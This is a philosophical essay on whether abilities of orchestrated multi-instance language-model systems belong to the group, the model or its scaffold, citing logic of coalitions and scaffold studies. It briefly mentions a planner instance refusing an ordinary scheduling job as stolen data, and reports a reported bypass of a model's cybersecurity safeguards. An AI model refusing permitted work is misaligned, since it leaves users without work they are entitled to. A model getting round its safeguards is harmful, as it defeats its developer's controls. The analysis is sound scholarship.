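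The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to each other for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. The hero concludes that simulating thought isn't thinking. By Ludwig's standard, the students didn't solve the translation problem either, because they didn't know there was one, and the credit goes to whoever organized them. By contrast, the philosopher David Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that together they produce someone who understands English, and they would be wrong. The students' ignorance is therefore poor evidence about whether the group as a whole understands.

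### When the members are instances

If instances of a language model are agents with intentions, Ludwig's analysis applies to the timetable system. "The system scheduled the exams" then means that there was one timetable, which the planner, the workers and the writer each helped to produce. The checking program would be a tool, like the straps that piano movers use. There would be no thinker besides the instances, even if none of them could have produced the timetable alone.

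Whether the instances worked *together* in Ludwig's sense would depend on their prompts. A worker told only to propose dates for one faculty shares no plan with the others and is more like one of the walkers on the lawn. The planner, or the engineer who wrote the scaffold, would then get the credit for using the workers to solve the problem. Adding a few lines about the common task to each worker's prompt might be enough to change this, which seems a small difference for the answer to depend on.

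In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) thinks there are good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. He considers the objection that a language model's answers may change with the prompt and so may not reflect any stable belief. In reply, he cites Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that accurate beliefs would help a model predict text, so training may well produce them. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found units inside language models that reliably encode places and times. List's test is whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat something as an agent. We can apply this test to a single instance or to the whole orchestrated system, and we may get different answers.

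If the instances are not agents, Ludwig's analysis has no agents to count, because nothing in the system contributes on purpose. One could argue that this helps the case for a thinking system. Neurons have no intentions either, and List quotes Daniel Dennett's remark that each of us is made of "mindless robots". Perhaps the timetable system is likewise a thinker made of unthinking parts. Ludwig doesn't extend his reasoning this way, but the argument has some merit. He and Rupert both object that the members' thoughts already explain what the group does. If the members have no thoughts, a belief of the system's own wouldn't duplicate anything.

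But a car engine is also made of unthinking parts, so this only removes an objection. Ludwig would still require the system to represent the problem as a problem for it and to try to solve it. If it doesn't, the people who used it solved the problem.

Whether the system could be an agent also depends on *why* the instances aren't. If the reason is Searle's, that running a program is never enough for understanding, it rules out the system too, because connecting several programs only makes a larger program. If the reason is that an instance's answers are too unstable to count as beliefs, the system might still have beliefs. Five workers might name five different days for the chemistry exam, while the notes file has a single entry that the clash reports help to correct and that the writer relies on. That entry behaves more like a stable belief than anything in the workers does, although Ludwig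 would ask whether it means anything to the system or only to those who read it.

The comparison with a brain is also weak because neurons are far simpler than the brain they belong to, while each instance runs a huge neural network. The instances exchange only a few pages of text. Someone who doesn't believe that one such network thinks needs a special reason to believe that seven of them think when they exchange notes.

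## Ascribing an ability to a group without ascribing cognition

Before using the timetable system, the university needs to know whether it will produce a timetable without clashes next term, but doesn't have to settle whether the instances think. On one view, having the capability just means that the system will produce such a timetable, so ascribing it requires no theory of cognition. Ludwig concedes that groups have capacities in this sense and finds the thesis trivial, but saying exactly when a group is able to do something takes some work.

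### Succeeding if it tried

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), adapt an old account of human abilities, on which a person is able to do something when they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin take no position on whether models are agents. People also ascribe abilities to things they don't consider agents, as when they say that a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture.

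On a simpler account, a model can do something if it reliably does it in some set of background conditions, for example with a suitable prompt. Harding and Sharadin think most researchers understand capabilities this way, and they agree that reliability is necessary. They imagine a program that picks every word fragment at random. It could produce any text, including a perfect timetable, but it is able to do very little.

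Their objection is that even reliable success can be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the right answer without adding. Similarly, someone who sorts vases by their condition may pick out all the forgeries in a collection, if the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Harding and Sharadin therefore propose, in slightly simplified form, that a model M can do X if and only if there are background conditions in which the following reliably holds:

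if X is the aim that best explains M's output, then M succeeds in doing X.

They call the first half of this conditional "trying", for convenience. To test for it, an evaluator changes the input and checks the output, which should change if the alteration matters to the task and stay the same if it doesn't. If the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, a model that is adding gives a new answer, but the model that follows the instruction to say 57 does not. The evaluator then discards the outputs that were not attempts and counts the successes among the rest.

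Suppose the timetable system runs 100 times. It produces a timetable without clashes in 70 runs and one with a clash in 10. In the other 20, the planner refuses the job because it mistakes the enrolment lists for stolen data. The system succeeds in 70% of all runs, but in 87.5% of the 80 runs in which it attempts the task. The 87.5% figure is better evidence of what the system can do, although the university may care more about the 70% figure. Harding and Sharadin add that the evidence gets weaker as the evaluator discards more outputs.

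### Trying in a system with many components

Harding and Sharadin leave open which test of trying would suit systems that contain language models as modules. The test for single models carries over to the timetable fairly well. A tester could enrol a student in two courses whose exams the system has scheduled for the same hour, and see whether one of the exams moves. The tester could also list the students in a different order, which shouldn't matter. But many timetables have no clashes, and a second run on the same lists may well produce a different one. After an irrelevant change, the tester should therefore check whether the timetable is still free of clashes, not whether it is identical.

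A group doesn't count as trying in this sense just because someone wrote a goal into its scaffold. Suppose the planner is prompted to produce a timetable without clashes, but a bug makes the checking program compare only exams within the same faculty. If the tester's student has clashing exams in two faculties, the group won't move either exam. Its output is then best explained by the aim of producing five separate faculty timetables, despite the prompt.

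A written goal isn't necessary either. An engineer could delete the common goal from every prompt and tell each worker only to move the exams named in its clash reports. If the program still checks everything and the scaffold keeps sending the reports, the system responds to clashes as before. The system still tries, although nobody has told any instance what the work is for.

The test can also give an answer when the instances behave differently. If one worker refuses its job and the other four carry on, only changes to the enrolments in those four workers' faculties affect the output. The run then counts as an attempt to schedule the exams of four faculties, which seems right.

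This kind of trying requires very little. If a builder moves an entrance to a lawn, the trails across it shift, but if the walkers change their coats, the trails stay where they are. By this test the walkers as a group are trying to connect the entrances, which Ludwig denies because none of them has that aim. If we sided with him because a model of the individual walkers explains the trails better than any aim does, we would also have to deny that the timetable system tries, since its messages explain its output without any aim. Harding and Sharadin mostly compare one aim with another, such as adding with repeating a number. If the test only compares aims, the walkers do try, and saying so implies nothing about minds. Harding and Sharadin say it doesn't matter whether this "really" deserves to be called trying.

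Harding and Sharadin's account also has to cover people who can dance, but not by trying to, because trying makes them nervous. To handle this case, they are willing to borrow an amendment from the literature on human ability: someone can do X if there is something practically available to them such that, if they tried to do *that*, they would typically do X. The amendment suits a collective well, because no component of the timetable system has to aim at the whole timetable. Each component only needs to have certain actions available, some combination of which produces the result.

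### What a group can ensure

Logicians had already worked out a similar idea for groups. Pauly, in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002), introduced coalition logic, in which [C]φ means that the group C can ensure that φ is true. *Beyond Ability* (2026) defines a model of this logic as a set of possible states, a record of which basic statements are true in each state, and an effectivity function E. For each state w and group C, E lists the sets of states that C can enforce at w. A group can enforce a set if its members have choices that lead to a state in that set whatever everyone else does. The formula [C]φ is true at w if the set of states in which φ is true is on C's list at w.

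The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) describes voting in the Council of the European Economic Community, which from 1958 to 1973 needed 12 votes to adopt a proposal from the Commission. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. No country could settle the result alone, but France, Germany and Italy together could ensure that a proposal passed.

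The main rule for combining groups is called superadditivity, and *A Logic of Inability* (2026) lists it among the axioms of the logic. If C and D have no members in common, then

([C]φ ∧ [D]ψ) → [C ∪ D](φ ∧ ψ).

If one group can ensure φ and another can ensure ψ, then together they can ensure both, provided they have no members in common. *Strategic Coalitions in Stochastic Games* (2019) explains that a shared member might have to do two different things at once.

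Suppose the science worker has to schedule the chemistry exam for Monday or Tuesday, and the arts worker has to do the same for the history exam. Both exams start at nine, and one student takes both courses.

| | History on Monday | History on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry on Monday | Clash | No clash |
| Chemistry on Tuesday | No clash | Clash |

Neither worker alone can ensure that there is no clash, since the other may pick the same day. But the science worker can ensure that chemistry is on Monday, and the arts worker can ensure that history is on Tuesday. By superadditivity, the pair can ensure both. A group that can ensure something can also ensure whatever follows from it, so the pair can ensure that there is no clash. None of this depends on what goes on inside the workers, so two machines with two buttons each would satisfy the same formulas.

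The logic gives the pair an ability that neither member has, but it also ascribes abilities to groups in which some or all members contribute nothing. Luxembourg's vote could never affect a Commission proposal, because the other countries' votes always add up to an even number. Yet France, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg count as able to pass one, since any group can do what some of its members can do. If no student took both courses, the science worker alone could "ensure" that no student has a clash between the two exams, even by choosing at random. The test for trying excludes this case, because the worker's choice wouldn't respond to anything relevant.

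In another respect, coalition logic is too strict, because ensuring something allows no failures. *Strategic Coalitions in Stochastic Games* allows for breakdowns with the formula [C]ₚφ, which means that coalition C has a strategy that avoids a breakdown with probability at least p and achieves φ if no breakdown occurs. When two separate groups combine, their joint guarantee has the higher of their two probabilities, because each group's guarantee holds whatever the others do. Ordinary success rates don't combine this way. If two workers each get their own part right in 90% of runs, independently of each other, both parts are right in only 81% of runs.

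### What the members know between them

A group also needs information to use its options well, and often no member has all of it. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) describes the standard case, in which one agent knows p, another knows that p implies q, and neither knows q, although they could work it out together. Logicians call q distributed knowledge in the group. For example, if the science worker knows only that Ana takes chemistry, and the business worker knows only that every chemistry student also takes accounting, then the two have distributed knowledge that Ana takes accounting.

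| Ana's courses | Possible as far as the science worker knows | Possible as far as the business worker knows | Possible for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and accounting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemistry but not accounting | Yes | No | No |
| Accounting but not chemistry | No | Yes | No |
| Neither | No | Yes | No |

On the most common definition, a group can rule out a situation if at least one member can, and something is distributed knowledge if it is true in every remaining situation. Only the first row remains, so the pair has distributed knowledge that Ana takes accounting.

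The two workers may never exchange a message. Galimullin and Kuijer call distributed knowledge hypothetical, because the members only have to be able to combine what they know. In *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, Ågotnes and Wáng (2016) show that a group can have distributed knowledge that a member could not gain from any conversation. For example, the pair can have distributed knowledge that "Ana's exams clash and the science worker doesn't know it." The science worker can never know this whole statement, because learning of the clash makes its second half false. Distributed knowledge concerns how things were before any sharing, so Ågotnes and Wáng add a separate operator for what is true after the members have shared everything.

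How members share information also matters. Galimullin and Kuijer compare 12 definitions of distributed knowledge. These differ on whether members share statements or pool information in some other way, how much they share, whether they take turns, and whether all of them or only one must learn the result. A scaffold's designer makes similar choices. The common definition allows any method of pooling, even merging databases or neural networks, but instances that exchange text can pass on only what they write down.

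### From information to a joint plan

Having the information still isn't the same as being able to act on it. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, imagine someone at a fork who knows that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. A winning choice exists, and the traveller knows that it exists, but doesn't know how to reach prosperity. For a group C, the difference is between

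knowing that it has a strategy: for every situation that C can't rule out, there is a joint plan that achieves φ

knowing how: there is a joint plan that achieves φ in every situation that C can't rule out.

Only the order of "every" and "there is" has changed, as in Ludwig's two readings of "We lifted a piano".

In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, three agents vote left or right, the majority decides, and right is the correct choice. The first and second agents can't tell the actual situation from one in which left would be correct. The second and third can't tell the actual situation from one in which right would also be correct. Each pair can outvote the remaining agent and knows that it has a winning vote. But only the second and third agents know how to win, because voting right works in every situation they consider possible.

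Memory matters too. Suppose the traveller must first choose between two paths, each ending at a fork. The correct turn is left at one fork and right at the other. The forks look the same, and the traveller arrives having forgotten which path they took. They know how to reach a fork where one road leads to prosperity, but not how to reach one where they will know which road that is. An instance that takes over a task without notes from its predecessor is in the same position, and a line in the notes file would be enough to help it.

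Naumov and Tao also prove a combination rule for know-how, but only for single-step plans. Liu and Wang (2025) allow longer plans in *Distributed Knowing How*. In one of their examples, one researcher can prove a lemma and another can prove a theorem given that lemma. In another, two doctors each know about one of a patient's two illnesses, and the right treatment for each illness depends on whether the patient has the other. Neither doctor alone knows how to cure either illness, but together they know how to cure both.

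The combination rule no longer always holds when there are several steps. In the timetable example, the science worker may be able to clear all its clashes in one round, and the arts worker in three. But by the time the arts worker finishes, its changes may have created new clashes for science. Even though each worker can reach its own goal, the two goals may never be met at the same time. One therefore can't work out what the timetable system can do by adding up what its components can do.

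Even a group that knows how in this sense may fail. Suppose the two workers with the chemistry and history exams know everything about the problem. The joint plan of holding chemistry on Monday and history on Tuesday is certain to work, so the pair counts as knowing how to avoid a clash. But the reverse plan works just as well. If the workers choose days at random without communicating, they clash half the time, and with ten such pairs of exams they would avoid every clash only about once in a thousand runs. Hawke observes in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* that coalition logic bypasses such coordination problems, apparently by assuming perfectly reliable communication between the members. The workers have the ability in practice only when something settles which plan they follow, such as a rule in the scaffold that the arts worker always chooses second.

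These logics also leave out the work of finding the plan. The enrolment lists determine which timetables are free of clashes, so by the definitions above, the workers know how to schedule the exams once they have the lists, before any of them has started. By the same standard, anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic already knows everything that follows from them. The formulas give an upper limit on what a group will manage with its options and information. One has to run the system to find out how close it comes to that limit.

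### What the outcomes leave open

The view is at its best when someone needs to predict or test a whole system, and it explains why testing the instances separately isn't enough. It also covers systems that can do less than their parts. Harding and Sharadin consider a model behind a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output. The filtered system can't produce such outputs, though the model would still produce them without the filter. (Whether an ability can depend on a thing's surroundings in this way, as an extrinsic disposition, is a further question.)

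For complex scaffolds, Harding and Sharadin suggest treating the model and scaffold together as a new model. Under their rule, anything evaluators hold fixed in every test is part of what they are testing. If the university always runs the same prompts and the same checking program, it can ascribe the ability to the whole arrangement, but Harding and Sharadin regard this choice as largely a convention.

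The view is less helpful when the task changes. Suppose the notes file contains last year's timetable and the system copies it with a few corrections. It may succeed every term for ten years and then fail when the university opens a new faculty. Harding and Sharadin would say that it had an ability specific to its usual conditions but lacked the general ability. They make the same distinction for an expert who has memorized every vase an auction house handles. The distinction is sound, but ten years of success don't show which kind of ability the system had.

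Evaluators can vary the task, but they need some idea of what to vary. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether premises entail a conclusion. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study in which McCoy and colleagues traced much of this success to three rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shares enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on new examples for which the rules gave the wrong answer. The researchers could construct those examples because they had a hypothesis about how the model got its results. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavior alone may not settle which aim best explains an output, and that evaluators may have to look inside the model. So their account depends on what explains an output as well as on outcomes, but that explanation needn't be a theory of mind.

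Accounts of cognition can help here because they direct attention to the process. Tracing the timetable system's representations, as Hutchins traced the bearings, shows that workers learn about clashes between faculties only through the checking program. This explains why the system succeeds. It also suggests that the system would cope with a sixth faculty if the program received that faculty's lists, and that it might schedule an exam on a public holiday, because the program doesn't check for holidays. But these predictions come from the description of the mechanism, and they would be the same if the mechanism were a computation and not a thought.

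The claim that the system thinks would add something if thinking implied a general ability to solve problems. Hutchins's proposal doesn't support that implication, since a cockpit that remembers its landing speeds may remember little else. Rupert's proposal gives it some support, because it holds that a cognitive system produces many kinds of intelligent behavior. But on that proposal, one would have to show that the system's mechanisms serve many kinds of task before counting it as a thinker, so the claim that it thinks couldn't supply the evidence for transfer to new tasks.

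## The case that the capability belongs to the underlying model

Perhaps the timetable system can schedule exams only because the model inside it already can. The prompts, the notes file and the clash reports would then let the model use its ability, as a piano lets a pianist play, without adding to that ability. Many engineers talk this way. In *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) write that the model supplies the intelligence and the harness turns it into work. This view also assigns the capability to something that lasts from one run to the next.

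### Capacities that people show only in groups

The philosopher Robert Wilson calls a similar view of human groups the social manifestation thesis. It holds that individuals have some psychological properties that they show only when they belong to a certain type of group. Wilson (2005), in *Collective memory, group minds, and the extended mind thesis*, gives the example of a crowd whose members are more emotional or less rational than they ever are alone. The heightened emotion may belong to each person, who shows it only in a crowd, rather than to a mind that the crowd itself has.

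Wilson reads Hutchins's navigation team in the same way. Storing and recalling a bearing takes several sailors and a log book, but he thinks we can most readily understand this as individual memory that extends to colleagues and instruments. In *Group-level Cognizing, Collaborative Remembering, and Individuals*, he imagines two people who together recall an event from the previous year. Neither can recall all of it, and each revises their part of the story in light of the other's. We could say that the pair remembers, or that each person remembers with the other's help. Wilson challenges defenders of group minds to find something that the second, more modest description can't explain. He leaves open whether the way nations commemorate their wars is such a case.

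He also explains why people talk about group minds so often. Human beings are our standard example of agents, so ascribing memories or intentions to a group makes it easier to see the group as something that acts and bears responsibility. For this reason, people could say that the timetable system "worked out" a schedule even if all the working out took place in the instances.

Wilson's thesis fits a worker that finds a better day for the chemistry exam after a clash report arrives. The worker does the reasoning, but has occasion to do so only because of the rest of the system. Wilson holds, however, that the group partly constitutes what the individual does, much as having a spouse partly constitutes being married. Someone who says that the scaffold only brings out the model's capability is therefore claiming more than he does. Each person in his example remembers only part of the event,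 so the parallel conclusion is that each worker can schedule some of the exams, not that any one worker can schedule them all.

### A key and its lock

Jennifer McKitrick's work on dispositions shows how a thing can have a power of its own that depends on its surroundings. A key has the power to open a particular door. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses that power, although nothing in the key has changed. McKitrick calls such a disposition extrinsic, because two exact duplicates can differ in whether they have it. Yet we ascribe the power to the key, not to the key and the lock together. In the same way, the capability to schedule the exams might belong to the model, even if the model has it only while a suitable scaffold exists.

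Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, rejects McKitrick's account, partly because he thinks an object would keep its dispositions in a world that contained nothing else. He notes that Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis also hold that all dispositions are intrinsic. Philosophers who hold this view could say that the key has the power to open any lock of a certain shape, and keeps that power whatever the locksmith does. The model would then have the capability to schedule exams in a suitable scaffold, and would have had it before anyone wrote such a scaffold. This is the version of the argument that fits talk of "bringing out" a capability.

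The lock also has a power, to be opened by that key. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis takes up C. B. Martin's point that dispositions can come in pairs, where two things are disposed to respond to each other's presence by jointly producing something. For example, salt can dissolve in water, and water can dissolve salt. By the same reasoning, the checking program has the capability to help produce a timetable when someone connects it to a suitable model. We can therefore ascribe the capability to the model on dispositional grounds, but those grounds give us no reason to prefer the model to its partners.

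### Seven copies of one model

The fact that all seven instances may be copies is a better reason. A surgical team can do what none of its members can because the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurse have had different training. The instances have had exactly the same training. Let f be the function that the weights compute, which turns the text in a context into new text. If worker i receives the instructions t and the enrolment lists Lᵢ, its proposal is

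pᵢ = f(t, Lᵢ).

The planner's division of the work and the writer's finished timetable each result from applying f to a different text. A single machine could process all seven contexts in turn and produce the same timetable. Apart from what the checking program does, any reasoning about exams in the system is the work of f.

The instances therefore differ in the information they have, but not in expertise. The planner never handles an enrolment list only because an engineer decided not to give it one. Even if no instance can schedule the exams with the prompt it has, the model may be able to.

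As it stands, though, this argument also implies that a single logic gate can play chess, which nobody would accept. Engineers can build any digital logic circuit from copies of one part, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. A chess computer's processor could therefore consist of millions of these gates. The gates are all alike, so the machine's ability to play chess comes from how they are connected and what program they run.

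Defenders of the model view have to show that the model is more like the clerk than the gate. Their case is fairly good when the scaffold is simple. A gate performs one trivial operation, so anyone who builds a chess player from gates has to put the knowledge of chess into their arrangement. The timetable scaffold, by contrast, contains no method for resolving a clash, so the worker that moves an exam has to weigh the alternatives itself. An equal-budget comparison would test whether one instance could do the whole job with as much computation as all seven.

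The argument from copies fails if the planner and the workers run on different companies' models, because there is then no single underlying model. Developers do build mixed systems, and Barbaste and colleagues describe one called Omnigent, a Databricks program that coordinates harnesses from eleven vendors. A defender could try to find which model has the capability by replacing them one at a time. If a different planner makes no difference but different workers ruin the timetable, the capability more plausibly belongs to the workers' model. But if only the planner's model can read scanned enrolment lists and only the workers' model can resolve clashes, each model has a capacity that it shows in the group, as Wilson's thesis allows, and neither has the capability to schedule the exams.

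The view also does not hold when a tool takes the decisive step. Suppose the planner passes all the enrolment lists to an ordinary scheduling program, which returns a finished timetable. The model has shown only that it can use a scheduler, and a much weaker model might have done just as well.

### Changing the model and the scaffold separately

Researchers can compare how much the model and the scaffold contribute by changing each independently. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) paired each of three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b) with each of two scaffolds. One scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the other has it call tools in a structured format. The team ran these six combinations more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains, from simulating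 molecules to identifying the ions in a solution. In nearly all settings, scores differed more between models than between scaffolds.

The researchers also gave the models diagnostic questions about each domain and estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They then used these estimates, along with the task and the scaffold, to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that their statistical model explained, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

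In a further experiment, the model started with steps from an earlier successful run in its context. For tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as predicting a material's properties with machine learning, one or two steps raised the success rate. For tasks that require testing hypotheses, such as identifying ions, the success rate rose only when the model received almost the whole solution. This fits the view that a scaffold can help a model with a step it could nearly complete on its own, but otherwise has to supply the answer.

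The figure of 1.5% is less decisive than it looks, because it depends on which scaffolds the researchers compared. Suppose three models get these percentage scores with three scaffolds:

| | Weak model | Average model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold A | 45 | 60 | 75 |
| Scaffold B | 41 | 56 | 71 |
| Scaffold C | 5 | 20 | 35 |

A researcher who tests only scaffolds A and B finds a variance of 150 between models and 4 between scaffolds, so the scaffold accounts for 4/154, or about 3%, of the total. With A and C, the variance between scaffolds is 400, so the scaffold accounts for 400/550, or about 73%, even though the models are the same. Ríos-García and colleagues compared two loops that each run a single instance, so their scaffolds are rather like A and B. They didn't test a team of instances, and their models date from 2024 and 2025.

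Larger differences between scaffolds can matter much more. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 command-line tasks, depending on the harness. In their own experiment, they planted nine weaknesses in a small program and looked for them with a model of only 1.2 billion parameters. A full pipeline built around the model found all nine. Without the hand-built components, the model pointed to two of the nine faulty lines and couldn't demonstrate any of the weaknesses in a running program. Conventional analysis tools had done nearly all the work in the full pipeline, and the one finding the researchers credited to the model duplicated another component's.

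Riegler and colleagues had repeatedly improved the pipeline against the same nine weaknesses, so they don't treat its perfect score as an estimate of how it would do on other software. The important finding is the gap between the two results, which used the same model and target. They didn't try larger models, and they don't claim that systems generally matter more than models.

The source-code study contains evidence for both sides. Its smallest harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code, a single tool and no way to coordinate several instances. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents try to solve problems reported in real software projects, it scores in the same range as systems about a thousand times larger. Developers reported these scores themselves, using different models at different times, and Barbaste and colleagues ran no benchmarks of their own. Still, the scores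 suggest that a good model needs little help with such tasks. According to the study, the larger harnesses mainly add safety, recovery from failures, cost control and ways to extend the system.

But Barbaste and colleagues also cite Lin and colleagues, whose software automatically improved a harness that began with a single tool. The improved harness reached 71.9% on the same test, and the improvement carried over to other families of models. It seems odd to credit any one model with a gain that moves with the harness from model to model.

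A defender could reply that all those models had the ability from the start and were waiting for the right harness. Whether this is more than a way of speaking depends on which scaffolds count. If p(M, S) is the success rate of model M in scaffold S, the model's capability could be defined as its best result in any scaffold from some permitted set:

c(M) = max p(M, S), for S in the permitted set.

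If the set includes every possible scaffold, any model can do anything, because a scaffold could contain the finished timetable. If it includes only a bare prompt, the model lacks the capability whenever the task requires more than that. The model view is most plausible when the set includes only scaffolds that organize the model's work without containing the method for the task. Organizing the work is hard to distinguish from supplying the method, especially if a stronger model wrote the scaffold.

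### The restriction of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the order applied inside the United States too, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the company said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used national security export controls. Anthropic's other models stayed available (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*). The restrictions ended on 30 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had first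 reviewed the security concerns.

Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Riegler and colleagues report that, as the company understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. They argue that this tested a whole system, made up of the model, the prompt and the task, whereas the restriction applied to the models. Anthropic said that the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The two sides had no agreed way to measure how much the method added or what it added to.

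The episode is weaker evidence against the model view than Riegler and colleagues suggest. A request to fix some code adds very little scaffolding, so it is natural to say that Fable 5 could find the flaws all along and that the safeguards had hidden this ability. Harding and Sharadin's filtered model is a similar case. A government should care about the model alone if it fears theft of the weights, but about the model and its safeguards together if it worries about what customers can do with the service. Here, the government lifted the restriction after its researchers had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong".

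Riegler and colleagues make a stronger case for their general point that one score for a model and its scaffold doesn't measure the model. The pipeline's score of nine out of nine would greatly overstate the small model's ability, and a poor harness could just as easily make a strong model look weak. They recommend reporting the model's contribution separately from the system's. A combined score can also hide mistakes in the test itself. An early version of their scoring program read the answers from comments in the test code and reported a perfect result.

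The question also affects how far to trust a developer's safety tests. A developer can try only some scaffolds, so its results are a lower bound, and someone with a better scaffold may get more out of the same model. Riegler and colleagues conclude that capability is "elicited, not intrinsic". But the results must be a lower bound on something, most obviously c(M), what the model can do in the best permitted scaffold, so their argument depends on some version of the model view. They also concede that the best reason to restrict access to a model is that its developer can't know what others will manage to do with it.

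They want whoever controls a system and can foresee what it will do to have the duty to test it. In their experiment, that is the builder of the harness. The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to providers, deployers, distributors and importers, and it is unclear whether someone who builds a harness around another company's model is any of these. Under guidance from July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. Building a harness takes no training computation. If the capability belongs to the model, this gap may not matter much, provided that the developer tests the model in good harnesses. If it belongs to the model and harness together, nobody may have a clear legal duty to find out what the combination can do.

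## Testing whether no component has the capability alone

Whether a capability belongs to the model or to the whole arrangement depends partly on the factual question of whether any component has it alone. Arguments for the collective usually start from the premise that none does. Theiner and colleagues build on this premise, and Ludwig accepts it for many human groups but denies that it shows group thought. The usual evidence is that a team succeeded at a task after one instance failed. But the team also did far more computation, and the instance may have lacked information that the team had. Whether the premise holds for a given system therefore depends on what one compares the team with.

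### One attempt, many attempts and the whole budget

The easiest comparison to pass is with each component exactly as it is, such as the planner without the enrolment lists. Almost any system whose designer has divided the work then meets the premise that no component has the capability alone, even if every member could have done the whole job.

A fairer comparison gives one instance the whole task. If the team's members run on different models, that instance should run on the best one, since a team score of 70% is little evidence of a collective capability if one member scores 72% alone. The instance could make several independent attempts, with a majority vote or a judge choosing among the answers, or it could use the team's whole budget on one long attempt.

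Suppose a university asks for the fewest time slots that can hold all its exams without a clash, and repeats the question for many sets of enrolments. One instance with all the data is right in 40% of attempts. A team is right in 70% of cases and uses as much compute as five attempts. There are two possible explanations for the 40%.

| | Every set of enrolments has a 40% chance of a right answer | The instance always solves 40% of the sets and never the others |
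|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40% | 40% |
| Majority of five attempts | 32% | 40% |
| At least one of five attempts is right | 92% | 40% |
| The team | 70% | 70% |

In the middle column, five separate attempts include a right answer more often than the team gives one. The model can find the number but can't recognize which attempt found it. The premise seems to hold there only if the team is compared with a single attempt or the majority vote, both of which it beats. In the last column, the team solves problems that the instance never solves, however often it tries. A single score of 40% is consistent with both cases. It also doesn't show how well one instance would do if it used the whole budget on one long attempt, which has to be tested separately.

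He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, arrange three of these comparisons as an "equal-budget ladder". They divide the number of tokens a team generates by the average number that one independent instance generates. The result, n, is the number of instances the team's budget would pay for. A team reaches the first level if it beats one instance, the second if it also beats the majority vote of n instances, and the third if it is right more often than at least one of the n is. If pₓ is the chance that one instance answers question x correctly, the standard for the third level is

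T(n) = 1 − the average over all questions of (1 − pₓ)ⁿ.

A vote or judge that picks one of the n answers can't do better than T(n), because it can't pick a right answer that isn't among them. He et al. conclude that a team scoring above T(n) must have got some of its right answers through exchanges between its members. This conclusion is sound as a comparison with separate attempts, but it leaves open whether one instance could do as well in a single long attempt, which T(n) doesn't limit.

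The third level is also stricter than the premise requires. A model that gives the right answer once in five attempts can't deliver it reliably unless there is a way to recognize it. The university can recognize a correct timetable, since its checking program can test any number of them, but it may have no way to tell whether a given number of slots is the smallest.

### When every instance sees the whole task

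In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves that when all instances already have the same evidence, messages between them add no information about the answer, because the transcript depends only on that evidence and on chance. The proof assumes an ideal reader who draws every conclusion the evidence allows. Real models don't, so discussion may still help them, but only as one way among others to use more computation.

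The same paper collects 516 team configurations from nine published studies. On average, the teams scored 3.2 percentage points below a single attempt, and 4.2 points below baselines with repeated attempts or a matched budget. These averages are weak evidence about teams in general, because six of the nine studies are sceptical audits and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose five of the nine without a search protocol. The effect of changing the baseline is more informative. In the studies that report both baselines, 123 team results beat a single attempt, but 53 of those did not beat repeated attempts. Most of those 53 gains over a single attempt could have been due to chance.

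Discussion uses many tokens because the members read each other's messages. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, a three-round debate among five instances used as many tokens as about 22 single answers. The debate scored 56.7% on a general knowledge and reasoning test, while a vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with fewer tokens. The debaters unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five instances that never communicated.

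A simple model explains how talking can make a good team worse. Suppose that in each round a wrong member becomes right with probability a, and a right member becomes wrong with probability b. If p is the members' average accuracy, after the round it is

p + (1 − p)a − pb,

and over many rounds it approaches a/(a + b). With a at 20% and b at 10%, that limit is about 67%. A team that starts at 50% rises to 55% after one round, but a team that starts at 80% falls to 76%, because it has more right answers to lose.

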